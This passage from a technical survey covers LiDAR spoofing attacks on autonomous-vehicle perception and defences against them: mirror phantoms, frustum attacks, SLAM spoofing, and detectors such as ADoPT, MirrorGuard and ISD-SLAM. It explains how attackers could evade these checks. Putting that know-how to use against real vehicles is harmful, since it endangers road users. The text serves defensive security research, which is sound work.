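These checks are more useful on a sensor that already limits injection. The Ouster OS1-32 and Hesai XT32, for example, registered too few false points to imitate a solid object nearby. On such a sensor, a beam or shadow check can catch the sparse false objects an attacker can still create.

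### Using shadows to find hidden objects

A shadow can also reveal an object that the object detector has missed. Hau, Demetriou and Lupu (2022), in *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, search the area ahead for shadows first and then look for whatever cast them:

1. Take a thin layer near the ground in an area 10 metres wide and 30 metres long, and divide it into cells 30 centimetres wide.
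2. Group neighbouring cells that contain no returns. Each group is a possible shadow.
3. Collect the returns that lie between the sensor and each empty cell.
4. Discard those that belong to an object the detector has already reported.
5. Group the rest and report each group as an obstacle.

The method matched 98.4% of the 10,426 labelled objects in this area across 7,480 KITTI scenes. It also reported obstacles that matched no label, giving a false-positive rate of 11.9%. Many of these obstacles were road dividers and traffic lights, which a vehicle should avoid anyway. The estimated distance to an object was off by 1.8 metres on average.

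The researchers simulated attacks in these tests only by deleting the object's label, assuming that hiding an object leaves its shadow intact. That assumption is reasonable for an adversarial object on a car's roof, where every range is correct, but jamming would fill the shadow with random returns. A removal attack that deletes all of an object's returns would leave the shadow but nothing for step 5 to group. The researchers left attackers who both hide an object and add points to its shadow for later work.

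The software took 36.5 seconds per scene, so the 2022 version can only analyse recordings. The forklift's method, which groups all points above the ground, finds many of the same obstacles much faster. Hau and colleagues acknowledge this alternative but argue that shadows still provide separate evidence.

### 3D-TC2: did earlier scans predict the object?

Real objects rarely appear suddenly, so *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) proposes checking detected objects against earlier scans. The check, called 3D-TC2, divides the scene into a grid seen from above. A neural network uses the earlier scans to predict which cells will contain a car, a cyclist or a pedestrian in the next one. The software then compares this prediction with the object detector's boxes for the new scan. An object passes if the network predicted its type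 for most of the cells in its box, and counts as a phantom otherwise.

In its original tests on nuScenes, 3D-TC2 detected more than 98% of the attacks that added a false car. It can process 41 scans a second, fast enough for a vehicle. Each attack lasted only one scan, however, so the earlier scans were always clean.

This kind of check needs two networks to be right. If the object detector draws a box in slightly the wrong place, or the other network loses track of a pedestrian, a real object can fail the test. Someone who steps out from behind a van also appears suddenly, so the check could reject a person the vehicle must not ignore.

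### ADoPT: does each group of points have a past?

Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *ADoPT*, avoid the object detector and compare the points themselves:

1. Estimate how every point moved from one scan to the next.
2. Use these movements to carry the points of the last ten scans, about one second of data, forward to the present.
3. Lay the new scan over the result and group neighbouring points.
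4. Discard every group that contains at least one predicted point.
5. Score what remains, and raise an alarm if the score exceeds 15.

Only groups with no counterpart in the past survive step 4. The score averaged 4.3 for clean scans and 35.3 for attacked ones.

The first step is the hardest, because false points in the new scan can pull the estimated movement towards them. ADoPT estimates the movement by minimising

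L = L_match + 2 L_coherence

L_match adds up the squared distance from each point to its nearest neighbour in the other scan, in both directions. L_coherence is large when points in the same group move differently. Without this term, part of a real car might appear to move towards a phantom, and the phantom would then seem to come from an object in the earlier scan.

Cho and colleagues compared ADoPT with CARLO and 3D-TC2 on nuScenes. The first three attack columns below cover phantoms of up to 200 points, and the last covers false cars of up to 64 points.

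| Check | Clean scans wrongly flagged | False cars detected | False cyclists detected | False pedestrians detected | Sparse false cars detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | 47–48% | 48% | 49% | 48% | 54% |
| 3D-TC2 | 17–21% | 99% | 95% | 57% | 54% |
| ADoPT | 5–9% | 97% | 98% | 95% | 85% |

CARLO flagged clean and attacked scans about equally often, so its alarms were almost no help in telling them apart. In the original tests it had detected 95% of false cars. Part of the difference in false alarms may come from counting scans instead of objects. If CARLO wrongly rejects 3% of real objects and a scan contains 20, it flags 46% of clean scans. But this can't explain the low detection rate. Cho and colleagues blame boxes that fit the objects poorly, and nuScenes was also recorded with a LiDAR that has half as many channels as KITTI's.

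The performance of 3D-TC2 also depends on the object detector. When the researchers replaced the detector with another common network, the share of false cyclists detected fell from 95% to 46%. A designer should therefore repeat such tests with the sensor and software that the vehicle will use.

ADoPT's reported results are probably somewhat optimistic. Cho and colleagues chose its grouping distance and minimum group size separately for the two kinds of attack, picking the values that best balanced detections against false alarms, but a vehicle doesn't know which kind to expect. At 10 scans a second, even a false-alarm rate of 4.5% means 1,620 false alarms an hour.

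ADoPT is also slow. It took 2.1 seconds to check a scan, during which a car at 60 km/h covers 35 metres. Merging nearby points cut the time to 0.7 seconds but lowered detection accuracy to about 87% of its original level.

Most of the phantoms that ADoPT missed touched a real object, so the software grouped the two together. Cho and colleagues consider this fairly harmless, since the vehicle has to avoid the real object anyway. This holds for a phantom within the outline of a parked car, but false points that make the car appear to extend a metre into the lane could still cause the vehicle to swerve or stop.

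A lasting attack is a more serious problem for both of the checks that compare successive scans. Once a phantom has gone undetected, it becomes part of the history used to judge the next scan, which then looks normal. Cho and colleagues suggest deleting false points as soon as ADoPT detects them, so that they never enter the history. This works only if ADoPT detects the phantom in every scan. At a detection rate of 95% per scan, the chance of at least one miss in 20 scans, or two seconds, is about 64% if the misses are independent. An attacker could also start with a few distant points, too few to form a group, and let the phantom approach at the speed of a real car.

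## Recognising false objects made by mirrors and glass

A mirror can create a phantom that lasts for many scans and moves as smoothly as a real object. The LiDAR's pulse bounces off the mirror, hits an object somewhere else and returns the same way. The measured range is the true length of this path, but the path bends at the mirror, so the object appears in the wrong place. Random timing and pulse fingerprints don't reveal the phantom, because the returning light is the sensor's own pulse.

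### Where the phantom appears

The measured range is the distance d₁ from the sensor to the mirror plus the distance d₂ from the mirror to the object:

r = d₁ + d₂

The LiDAR records the return at this range in the direction it sent the pulse, as if the light had travelled in a straight line.

Suppose a mirror 6 metres straight ahead of the LiDAR is turned by 45 degrees, so that it sends the beam left to a parked car 4 metres from the mirror. The light travels 20 metres out and back in about 67 nanoseconds, so the LiDAR reports a surface 10 metres straight ahead. In metres forward and left of the LiDAR, the car is at (6, 4) and its phantom is at (10, 0).

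For any flat mirror, the phantom of a real point q appears at the point's mirror image:

q′ = q − 2((q − m) · n) n

Here m is a point on the mirror and n is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to the mirror. In the example, m is (6, 0) and n is (−1, 1)/√2. The second term is then (−4, 4), and subtracting it from (6, 4) gives (10, 0).

Because the LiDAR's position does not appear in this formula, the phantom of a parked car stays in one place on the map while the vehicle drives past, as a real parked car would. If the mirror reflects the vehicle itself, the phantom moves whenever the vehicle does.

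A mirror can also hide an object. In an upright mirror, the image of a level road is level too, so the returns look like more road. In one test in *Seeing is Deceiving*, a 60 by 40 centimetre mirror hid a traffic cone 4 metres in front of a stationary car at all four mirror angles tested. Autoware marked the cone's position as free space. Searching the scan for gaps would not have helped, because returns from the reflected road filled the gap.

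Windows, wet roads and glossy car bodies can cause the same errors as a reflector that somebody placed on purpose. While driving, the vehicle should ignore the false object in either case.

### The roadside-mirror tests

For the main experiment in *Seeing is Deceiving*, researchers fixed about $60 worth of square mirror tiles to a board at the corner of a junction on their campus. A car with a 128-channel Ouster LiDAR on its roof approached from 20 metres away at 8 km/h and made the turn. The team tried three mirror areas and three angles.

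A larger mirror made the phantom look more solid. At 30 degrees, the highest number of false returns in a scan rose from 25 with the smallest mirror to more than 400 with the largest. With two tiles, Autoware's object detector labelled the phantom "unknown". It reported a car with 65% confidence with four tiles and 74% with six.

The angle determined when and where the phantom appeared. At 30 degrees it appeared suddenly when the car was within a few metres of the mirror, and Autoware braked hard. At 60 degrees it appeared before the turn and lasted longer. At 45 degrees it flickered between scans.

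In the braking tests, Autoware controlled the car and stopped it in every successful attack, but the researchers don't report how many attempts failed. They ran all the tests at low speed in clear, dry weather.

### A learned detector, heat and second echoes

*ReAL* (Solanki, Beirne and colleagues, 2025) trains a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between two groups of examples, to recognise interference from reflective surfaces. It uses the ranges and widths that a LiDAR measures. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) points out that ReAL's developers tested it in a laboratory, at short range, with a 2D LiDAR. ReAL also doesn't mark which returns are reflections, so it can detect the interference but not isolate it.

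A thermal camera can show whether a reported object is warmer or cooler than its surroundings. *Seeing is Deceiving* reports that the place where the LiDAR falsely detected a car was as warm as the ground around it. In the cone test, the mirror showed up as a cool rectangle on the warm road. The method needs an extra, calibrated camera with a clean lens. Hot weather reduces the contrast, and the camera may miss small or distant mirrors. A parked car that has cooled to the temperature of the road might also be mistaken for a phantom.

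Some LiDARs can report two echoes for each pulse. A mirror sends most of the light on to the reflected object but returns a little of it directly, so the mirror produces a weak echo and the object a stronger one. Kim and Paek (2025), in *LiDAR Reflection Recovery via Shadow Boxing*, use the weak echoes to find the mirror. Only 0.4% of returns in their scans were second echoes, but these formed a dense group on the mirror's surface. The software fits a plane to this group, treats the returns behind it as reflections, and uses the mirror formula to move them to the object's real position. In one test, this recovered the far side of a person whom the LiDAR could not see directly.

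The method assumes a rectangular mirror with a frame. The number of second echoes varied greatly with the mirror's angle. Kim and Paek tested the method indoors with an air purifier, a toy duck and a person. It processed 8.8 scans a second with a graphics card, close to the sensor's rate of 10, but only 2.7 without one.

The full waveform contains still more information, which helps when a scene contains glass. A window lets some light through, so one pulse may produce echoes from the glass, from a real object behind it and from a reflected object. *Ghost-FWL* (2026) provides 24,412 waveform scans from ten scenes, with separate labels for objects, glass, false reflections and noise. Recording the scans required tapping into the LiDAR's internal hardware.

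### MirrorGuard, step by step

Bouferroum and colleagues designed MirrorGuard for LiDARs that report a single return per pulse, with its brightness. It needs no training, camera or map. For each scan, the software does the following:

1. *Find flat boards.* Remove the ground and group the remaining returns. Any group that is flat, nearly upright, 2 to 18 metres away and made up of at least 80 returns could be a mirror. Mark those at least three times as bright as other objects at the same range.
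2. *Look behind them.* Find groups of returns that lie beyond a board, with at least half their returns inside the board's outline as seen from the sensor.
3. *Test for an opaque surface.* Check that at least half of the group's beams would have had to pass through a bright board.
4. *Test for darkness.* Compare the group's brightness with that of other objects at a similar range.
5. *Confirm.* Follow the group until there is enough evidence, which takes at least four scans for most phantoms.
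6. *Remove.* Delete the confirmed group and neighbouring dark returns that belong to it.

For step 3, the software calculates how far along the beam the board lies:

λ = (m · n) / (p · n)

Here p is the reported position of the return. If λ is between 0 and 1, the board stands between the sensor and p. In the earlier example λ is 0.6, so the beam meets the mirror after 6 of its 10 metres. If the board is opaque, no direct return can come from beyond it.

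Step 4 relies on the mirror weakening the light twice. A mirror that reflects 90% of the light each time leaves 81%, but the phantoms in the real recordings had only 14 to 17% of the brightness of their surroundings. Even a mediocre mirror would not explain such a large drop. Much of it probably comes from the reflected car, whose smooth paint sends little light back to a LiDAR, so a phantom's darkness would depend partly on which object the attacker chose to reflect.

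Step 5 combines the evidence into a score:

score = min(n, 30) × ω × ln(1 + N) / (√r × (1 + (κ/0.25)²))

Here n is the number of scans in which the group has appeared, ω is the share of the group inside the board's outline, N is its number of returns and r is its range in metres. κ is the group's brightness divided by that of its surroundings. To avoid dividing by a tiny number, the software always divides by at least 1, the brightness of a perfectly white matt surface. In the tests, the surroundings were always darker than that, so κ equalled the group's own brightness.

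MirrorGuard confirms a phantom after at least four scans if the score is above one limit or κ is below another. It sets both limits once per sensor, using the first six seconds of a drive. The score limit is twice the highest score for any group in that period, and the κ limit is half the lowest κ. On the real sensor, the limits were 5.4 for the score and 0.049 for κ.

For example, a group of 100 returns at 10 metres, entirely inside the outline and with a κ of 0.01, scores 5.8 after four scans and passes. With a κ of 0.25, the group takes eight scans to pass because its score grows half as fast. Two additional alarms cover phantoms with few returns.

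MirrorGuard holds back the returns from the direction of a suspected mirror while it waits for confirmation. This lets it delete a phantom from the first scans in which the phantom appeared. All other returns go straight to the driving software.

### Results on nine real recordings

Bouferroum and colleagues tested MirrorGuard on the nine drives past the roadside mirror, one for each combination of area and angle. They labelled 21,837 phantom returns by hand in 224 scans. MirrorGuard removed 96.31% of them with a precision of 98.30%, and recall was at least 93% in every recording. It wrongly removed 483 of 22.9 million other returns. Processing a scan took 59 milliseconds on average on a server processor.

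Checking only whether a group lies inside a board's outline gave a precision of 58%, because many real objects stand behind flat things when seen from a car. Adding the test for an opaque surface raised precision to 91%. Leaving the darkness tests out of the full method reduced recall to 89% but hardly affected precision.

The older checks failed on the same phantoms. CARLO's test for beams that pass through an object missed all 191 phantoms when the box fitted tightly, and ADoPT's comparison with earlier scans also missed them all. These misses make sense because the reflected car is solid, so its image blocks beams as the car does, and the image is also consistent with earlier scans. Shadow-Catcher flagged 68% of the phantoms but also every comparable real car in a simulation, so its alarms did not help tell them apart. Bouferroum and colleagues rebuilt these checks from their published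 descriptions and gave ADoPT perfect knowledge of how objects moved, which should have helped it.

The nine recordings come from one site, one sensor and one type of mirror. The designers also based the limits of one of the two additional alarms on known characteristics of this attack. That probably had little effect on the result, because recall was still 94% without either alarm.

On two public recordings of city driving, MirrorGuard removed none of the 64,006 returns from objects in the vehicle's path, but it removed parts of a few dark real objects elsewhere. The recordings contain only 459 scans, or about 46 seconds at 10 scans a second, so it is hard to judge how often MirrorGuard would remove returns from real objects in ordinary traffic.

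### Five learned detectors

The researchers also trained five published machine-learning models to label individual returns as phantom or real. They trained each model on seven recordings, set its threshold on an eighth and tested it on the ninth. In a second test, they trained the models only on simulated drives and tested them on the real recordings. The table gives averages over three training runs.

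| Method | Recall, real training data | Precision, real training data | Recall, simulation only | Precision, simulation only | Processor time per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorGuard (no training) | 96.3% | 98.3% | – | – | 59 ms |
| LightGBM | 55.8% | 34.8% | 21.7% | 0.9% | 196 ms |
| PointNet | 47.8% | 43.8% | 32.1% | 0.7% | 618 ms |
| WeatherNet | 70.2% | 62.5% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 664 ms |
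| SalsaNext | 88.8% | 99.2% | 56.1% | 0.9% | 287 ms |
| LMNet | 98.4% | 97.2% | 3.1% | 2.9% | 523 ms |

When trained on real data, LMNet performed about as well as MirrorGuard. The test favoured the models because the training recordings showed the same site and phantom as the test recordings. When all recordings at one of the two outer mirror angles were left out of training and used for testing, LMNet's average recall fell to 50% and SalsaNext's to 61%.

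All five models were useless on the real sensor when trained only in simulation. At a precision of 0.9%, a model deletes about 110 good returns for every phantom return it removes. The same models found at least 96.6% of phantom returns in new simulated drives, so testing only in the simulator would not have revealed the problem. MirrorGuard, by contrast, got the same result on the real recordings with limits set in the simulator, although the simulator's brightness values came partly from those recordings.

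The speed comparison depends on the hardware. SalsaNext and WeatherNet took about 20 milliseconds per scan on a graphics card, less than MirrorGuard took on a CPU.

### Does the vehicle still stop?

To test the effect on driving, Bouferroum and colleagues had Autoware drive a simulated car past the mirror at angles of 45 and 60 degrees. The car stopped for the phantom in all 10 drives at each angle without MirrorGuard, but never stopped with it. The car also didn't stop for a board that reflected nothing, so the phantom must have caused the stops.

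The halts lasted less than two seconds, but even a short halt can be dangerous. In each of five further drives at 45 degrees, a following car crashed into the stopped vehicle. There were no crashes with MirrorGuard. These drives show that the phantom reliably stops this software in this scene, but they don't give a success rate for other scenes, because the repeats differed only in when the software started.

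MirrorGuard's main drawback is delay. Held returns reached Autoware 0.73 seconds after the scan, compared with 0.13 seconds for the others. At 30 km/h, the car travels 6.1 metres in 0.73 seconds. The hold covers every return in the board's direction, including those in front of it, so returns from a person walking past a bright sign could reach the driving software late. An attacker might put up a plain bright board to cause this delay. Passing held returns on after one scan may be the better choice where pedestrians are common, since it would lower recall only from 96.3% to 94.9%.

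### An attacker who knows the method

Making the phantom brighter is the obvious way to get past the darkness test. The researchers simulated this by doubling the brightness of the phantom returns. Recall fell to 89.30% on the real recordings and 81.6% in simulation. In simulation, the software confirmed the phantoms as early as before but deleted fewer of the returns around them. In ten simulated drives with the brighter phantom, Autoware did not stop.

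A designer who expects even brighter phantoms can switch the darkness tests off. Recall then stays at 89.2% on the real recordings, even at 100 times the original brightness. Finding an object that produces a bright phantom may also be harder than expected, since the phantom of a white car was no brighter than the others.

The attacker could instead try to make MirrorGuard delete something real by placing the phantom next to it. In simulation, this removed at most 7.2% of a pedestrian's returns and 1.2% of a car's, which should leave enough for an object detector. Making the mirror harder to find had a moderate effect, with recall falling to 89% when the researchers deleted three quarters of the board's own returns.

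Driving speed can also cause the confirmation step to fail. On a straight simulated road at 35 km/h, MirrorGuard missed the phantom in one of five drives at 45 degrees and one of five at 60 degrees. In both missed cases, the phantom appeared in only three scans, one fewer than the method requires. These brief phantoms did little harm here because Autoware reported each one at most once.

### Hidden objects, curved mirrors and windows

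MirrorGuard only removes phantoms, so it offers no protection when a mirror hides a real object such as the traffic cone. Its geometry also assumes one flat, stationary mirror. A curved or moving mirror, or a second reflection, would put the phantom somewhere the formulas don't predict. An attacker who knows the limits could use a mirror too small to count as a board.

Bouferroum and colleagues have not tested other real sites, other LiDAR models, rain or fog, or mirror angles between the three they recorded. When they simulated sensors with fewer channels, recall stayed above 97% with 32 channels, but another manufacturer's sensor may measure brightness differently.

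Glass is a particular problem because LiDAR can detect real objects behind its flat surface. If a person is standing behind a glass door that is bright enough to count as a mirror, and their clothes are dark, MirrorGuard could delete their returns just before the person steps outside. The city recordings included a row of shop fronts, where MirrorGuard removed nothing from the vehicle's path, but nobody has tested it specifically on glass buildings.

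## Comparing the LiDAR with cameras and motion sensors

LiDAR data alone can't always show whether some returns come from a person behind glass, a reflection or an attacker's laser. The vehicle's other sensors measure different things, so false LiDAR data will often conflict with theirs. Software can check the obstacles detected by the LiDAR against camera images, and the pose it calculates from the scans against data from wheel and inertial sensors.

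### From a LiDAR object to a box in the image

To compare the two sensors, software calculates where each LiDAR point should appear in the camera image. It first converts the point from the LiDAR's coordinates to the camera's, using a rotation and shift that engineers measured during calibration. If the point is then x metres to the right of the lens, y metres below it and z metres ahead, its pixel is

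u = f x / z + u₀, v = f y / z + v₀

where f is the focal length in pixels and (u₀, v₀) is the centre of the image. With f = 1,000, a point 2 metres to the right and 20 metres ahead appears 100 pixels right of centre, and a car 1.8 metres wide at that distance covers 90 pixels. If the camera has turned by one degree since calibration, everything near the centre is about 17 pixels out of place.

The software then draws a box around the projected points and looks for a match among the boxes that a neural network has drawn around objects in the image. The usual measure of a match is the area the two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together. If both boxes are 90 pixels wide and equally high, but one is shifted 30 pixels sideways, the result is 60/120, or 0.5.

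Autoware labels a group of LiDAR points as an object only if the group overlaps enough with a bounding box from the camera. This can filter out phantom objects, but it doesn't help when real returns disappear. Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Sensor-Fusion-Vulnerabilities in autonomous driving systems against LiDAR attacks*, simulated an attacker who erased the returns from a parked car. The vehicle hit the car in all five runs, whether or not it used a camera. Even if the camera detects the car, there are no LiDAR points to match with its bounding box. A consistency check therefore also has to raise an alarm when the camera detects an object where the LiDAR has no returns.

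Liu and Park (2021), in *Seeing is Not Always Believing*, combine several comparisons in a defence called LIFE, for vehicles with a LiDAR and stereo cameras:

- *Objects*: do the objects found by the LiDAR and the camera match in the image?
- *Points*: do distinctive points in the camera images have LiDAR returns at the right depth?
- *Predictions*: does each sensor's new data resemble what a learned model predicted?

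In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) consider LIFE well suited to detecting simple phantoms, which have no counterpart in the camera image. They found that many networks that combine camera and LiDAR data resist such phantoms without a separate defence. Simple phantoms generally fooled three of the four tested networks less than 5% of the time. The fourth was more vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

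### The frustum attack

A single image does not contain the range to an object. In the formula above, a point 2 metres to the right at a distance of 20 metres has the same u as a point 3 metres to the right at 30 metres. All the positions that project into one box in the image form a frustum, a pyramid with its tip cut off, which widens with distance.

Hallyburton and colleagues exploit this by placing false returns in the frustum of a real car, in front of or behind the car. The false returns project onto the car's image, so they seem consistent with the camera data. The software may then report an extra car, or the real car at the wrong distance.

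The researchers simulated more than 75 million of these attacks on seven object detectors, four of which also used a camera. For nearly every target car 15 to 40 metres away, at least one combination of distance and number of points (up to 200) produced a false object. A single attempt would succeed less often, because this result only required one of the combinations to work. The team also used laser equipment to move false points along a real car's frustum, but both the LiDAR and the laser were stationary.

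LIFE would probably miss the attack. Its developers had reported that it often fails when false points are behind or very near a real object. Hallyburton and colleagues reached the same conclusion from its design, without running it. They tested CARLO, and at least 92% of the successful attacks got past it. Shadow-Catcher stopped more of them but wrongly rejected 64 to 97% of the real objects detected by the four camera-LiDAR networks. It had wrongly flagged only 6.9% of real objects in its original tests, but those tests used hand-labelled boxes, which are more accurate than the ones a vehicle's software produces.

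### Adding range and time to the comparison

A second camera can supply the missing range. The same point appears at slightly different places in the two images, and the difference in pixels, called the disparity, is

d = f b / z

where b is the distance between the cameras. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, calculate the disparity from the images and, separately, from the LiDAR's ranges. They count a LiDAR point as inconsistent if the two values differ by more than 3 pixels and by more than 5%. If the share of inconsistent points exceeds a threshold, the software raises an alarm.

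On 1,000 sets of KITTI data, this method detected more than 99% of attacks. Comparing objects alone detected at most 65%, because it missed attacks that didn't affect an object. However, the attacks were easy to detect. The false LiDAR object was 2.5 metres wide and 6 to 10 metres away, and the bright spot added to a camera image had a radius of at least 187 pixels in an image 375 pixels high.

A frustum attack would be much harder to detect. With a focal length of 700 pixels and cameras half a metre apart, the disparity is 35 pixels at 10 metres and 17.5 at 20 metres, so a phantom 10 metres behind a nearby car fails the test. But the disparity is 11.7 pixels at 30 metres and 8.8 at 40 metres, and a difference of 2.9 pixels passes. The attack may also add too few points to stand out. If 20,000 LiDAR points fall inside the image, 200 false ones raise the inconsistent share by only one percentage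 point, whereas normal scenes in the KITTI test had shares of up to about 20%. Testing each reported object separately would be better.

*PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) checks whether sensor data are consistent over time as well as in space. This could help against a phantom whose position fits the image but whose movement does not. However, an attacker can make the movement plausible too by spreading false detections over time. In one of Hallyburton and colleagues' simulations, five false detections over one second made the car ahead appear to pull away, which would cause adaptive cruise control to speed up.

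None of these comparisons works if an attacker deceives both sensors consistently. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) added a false car or pedestrian to both the image and the point cloud in 400 KITTI scenes, and the object detector reported it in 85.5% of them. The paper edited recorded data, which assumes that an attacker could project the image and inject the LiDAR returns at the right place and time. The detector, PointPillars, normally uses only LiDAR points, so the false points may account for much of the success.

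### Which sensor is wrong?

A disagreement between the LiDAR and the camera is not enough to identify its cause. If the LiDAR detects a person and the camera does not, an attacker may have injected the LiDAR returns. But the person may also be real and standing in the dark, someone may have dazzled the camera, the image network may have missed the person, or the calibration may be wrong.

More sensors can narrow down the cause. In *Spatial-Temporal Anomaly Detection for Sensor Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, Higgins, Jha and Wallom (2022) simulated three distance sensors in a row. A false reading raised the total residual most when it came from the middle sensor, because it conflicted with the readings from two neighbours instead of one.

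The disparity test has the same limitation. With one LiDAR and two cameras, an attack on any of the three raises the same alarm. Zhang and colleagues (2021) therefore add a third camera and run three comparisons, all using camera 3 as the reference. If the attacker has affected only one sensor, the pattern of alarms identifies it:

| Attacked sensor | LiDAR against camera 1 | LiDAR against camera 2 | Camera 1 against camera 2 |
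|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| Camera 1 | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| Camera 2 | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Camera 3 | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |

In tests on KITTI data, the camera method identified the right sensor 98% of the time. With n cameras and one LiDAR, it can identify up to n − 2 attacked sensors, or four out of seven when there are six cameras. Fawzi and colleagues proved that recovery from arbitrary attacks requires fewer than half the sensors to be attacked. The camera method can exceed that limit because it assumes that every comparison involving an attacked sensor raises an alarm, so it doesn't allow for attacked sensors that agree with one another.

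When the cause of a conflict remains unclear, *Seeing is Deceiving* proposes a monitor that lowers the software's confidence in the disputed object, or slows the vehicle until later measurements resolve the conflict. Slowing down is safer, because lower confidence could lead the vehicle to ignore a real person whom the camera has missed.

### How false returns shift the pose

Checking LiDAR obstacles against camera images does little to protect the pose estimate. A false wall 50 metres to the side is not in the vehicle's way and may be outside the camera's view, but scan matching still uses its returns.

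Scan matching minimises the total squared distance between matched points, so every false return shifts the estimated position. Suppose 300 returns from real walls give the vehicle's correct position along a road, and 100 false returns imply a position 1 metre further back. If all returns have equal weight, the estimate is 100/400 of a metre, or 25 centimetres, too far back. In an open area with only 50 useful real returns, the same 100 false returns cause an error of 67 centimetres. Real software then matches the points again from the new position, so the error may shrink or grow.

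*SLAMSpoof* uses this effect to predict where a vehicle is most vulnerable. It finds the direction in which the scan constrains the position least, then identifies the returns that contribute most to the constraint in that direction. Between buildings, these returns come from many directions, so the ones outside the attacked sector can keep the estimate correct. In open areas, they tend to come from one sector, which a single attacker can cover. In simulations with a false wall, the average error of one matching program was 0.6 metres in the least vulnerable places and 16.7 metres in the most vulnerable. An operator could use these predictions to decide where a route needs other position sensors.

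On a real ground vehicle, jamming caused errors of 4.2 to 8.4 metres in three localisation programs, and injection caused errors of 2.8 to 4.8 metres. The researchers had limited the LiDAR's range to 50 metres, and the programs used no other sensors.

Nagata and colleagues made the attack work among buildings too. A false wall that stays at a fixed distance from a moving LiDAR is evidence that the vehicle is standing still, but the real surroundings usually outweigh it. In D-SLAMSpoof, the false wall moves towards or away from the sensor, so each scan is inconsistent with the previous one. The movement is small enough that the software still accepts the false points as matches, and the wall's shape makes the errors point in a consistent direction, so they add up from scan to scan.

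The researchers simulated attackers at 100 places along each of three courses, using three programs for SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping, in which a vehicle builds a map while finding its position on it). They counted an attack as successful if the position error reached 3 metres. Attacks using static walls succeeded in 22.8% of cases, and those using moving walls in 87.2%. *SLAMSpoof* had suggested combining LiDAR with an inertial sensor as a defence, but two of the three programs already did so.

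In a real indoor test with a VLP-16, the moving-wall attack succeeded in nearly 100% of trials. Each trial was one run of the software on a recorded attack, and the researchers ran it 100 times per recording with different random settings. The recorded attacks therefore reliably misled the software, but the result is weaker evidence of how often a new attack would succeed.

The 3-metre criterion is also far looser than a road vehicle needs. According to the same papers, a sideways deviation of 0.29 metres on a local road or 0.74 metres on a highway is enough to reach the lane line. The success rates therefore leave out many errors that could be dangerous. A 3-metre error along the lane, though, would not take the vehicle out of it.

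Random timing or pulse fingerprints make it harder to inject a wall of a chosen shape into a LiDAR's data. Fukunaga and Sugawara simulated a random attack that works despite timing randomisation, but the position error it caused was mainly vertical. In *MirrorDrift* (2026), Nagata, Koide and colleagues used a moving mirror to disturb SLAM without injecting any light.

### ISD-SLAM: checking the pose against dead reckoning

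A laser aimed at the LiDAR does not affect the wheel or inertial sensors. ISD-SLAM, the defence that Nagata and colleagues propose, therefore compares the motion estimated by SLAM with dead reckoning:

1. *Detect.* Calculate one residual for heading and one for speed, and raise an alarm if their weighted sum is too large.
2. *Switch.* Discard the SLAM pose and use dead reckoning.
3. *Restart.* When the attack ends, start SLAM again to clear its accumulated errors.
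4. *Reconnect.* Join the new path to the old one, so the vehicle's position doesn't jump.

The weighted sum is

D = w_h E_h + w_s E_s

where E_h is the heading residual, E_s is the speed residual, and the weights w_h and w_s add up to 1. The heading residual depends on the cosine of the angle between the two headings. If E_h is one minus the cosine, a difference of 30 degrees gives 0.13. With a speed difference of 0.5 m/s and equal weights, D is then 0.32.

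A cosine hardly changes at small angles, so a heading difference of one degree adds less than 0.0001 to D. At 10 m/s, the same difference moves the vehicle 0.17 metres sideways every second, enough to reach the 0.29-metre limit in under two seconds. A residual based on the angle itself would be more sensitive to small heading errors.

In simulation, ISD-SLAM detected attacks with a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.97, and prevented the sharp growth in position error that occurred without it. An optimisation program had chosen the weights and threshold beforehand on a different course. Nagata and colleagues acknowledge that good weights are difficult to choose for an unknown route. Precision and recall don't measure how far the pose had already shifted when the alarm came.

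DefenSLAM, an earlier defence from the same group, removes the injected points. This might let the vehicle keep using the rest of the scan, but DefenSLAM needs the raw waveform, as PULSAR-Net does. ISD-SLAM works with ordinary sensors but discards the whole LiDAR pose during an attack.

For step 4, Nagata and colleagues estimate the vehicle's movement between the alarm and the restart by assuming constant velocity. If a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s brakes at 3 m/s² as soon as the alarm comes, it stops after 3.3 seconds and 17 metres, but the constant-velocity estimate for that time is 33 metres. Measured wheel and inertial data would give a better estimate if the vehicle turns or brakes.

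### Drift during a long attack

To see how quickly dead reckoning can drift, suppose a car drives straight at 10 m/s, its wheel sensors overestimate distance by 1%, and its estimated heading drifts by 0.02 degrees a second. These values are assumed, and real sensors may be better or worse. After t seconds, the error along the road is 0.01 × 10 × t metres. The sideways error is 10 × ω × t² / 2 metres, where ω is the heading drift, about 0.00035 radians a second.

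| Time since the switch | Distance driven | Error along the road | Sideways error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 100 m | 1.0 m | 0.17 m |
| 20 seconds | 200 m | 2.0 m | 0.70 m |
| 30 seconds | 300 m | 3.0 m | 1.6 m |
| 60 seconds | 600 m | 6.0 m | 6.3 m |

The sideways error reaches 0.29 metres after about 13 seconds. In the driving tests, the roadside equipment began tracking at 110 metres. An attacker who attacks the car over the last 110 metres of its approach would affect it for 11 seconds, so the car would probably stay in its lane if the pose was accurate when the alarm came. A delivery robot moving at 1 m/s would take 110 seconds to travel that distance, and its sideways error would reach 2.1 metres. An attacker in a following vehicle could continue the attack for even longer.

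Restarting SLAM doesn't remove this drift, because the new path begins at the drifted position. The vehicle needs a map or another position sensor to correct the drift. The software also has to confirm the attack is over before restarting SLAM, or it may include the false wall in its new map. A vehicle should therefore limit how far it drives on dead reckoning, and slow down or stop before its likely position error exceeds the space around it.

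### Integrity monitoring

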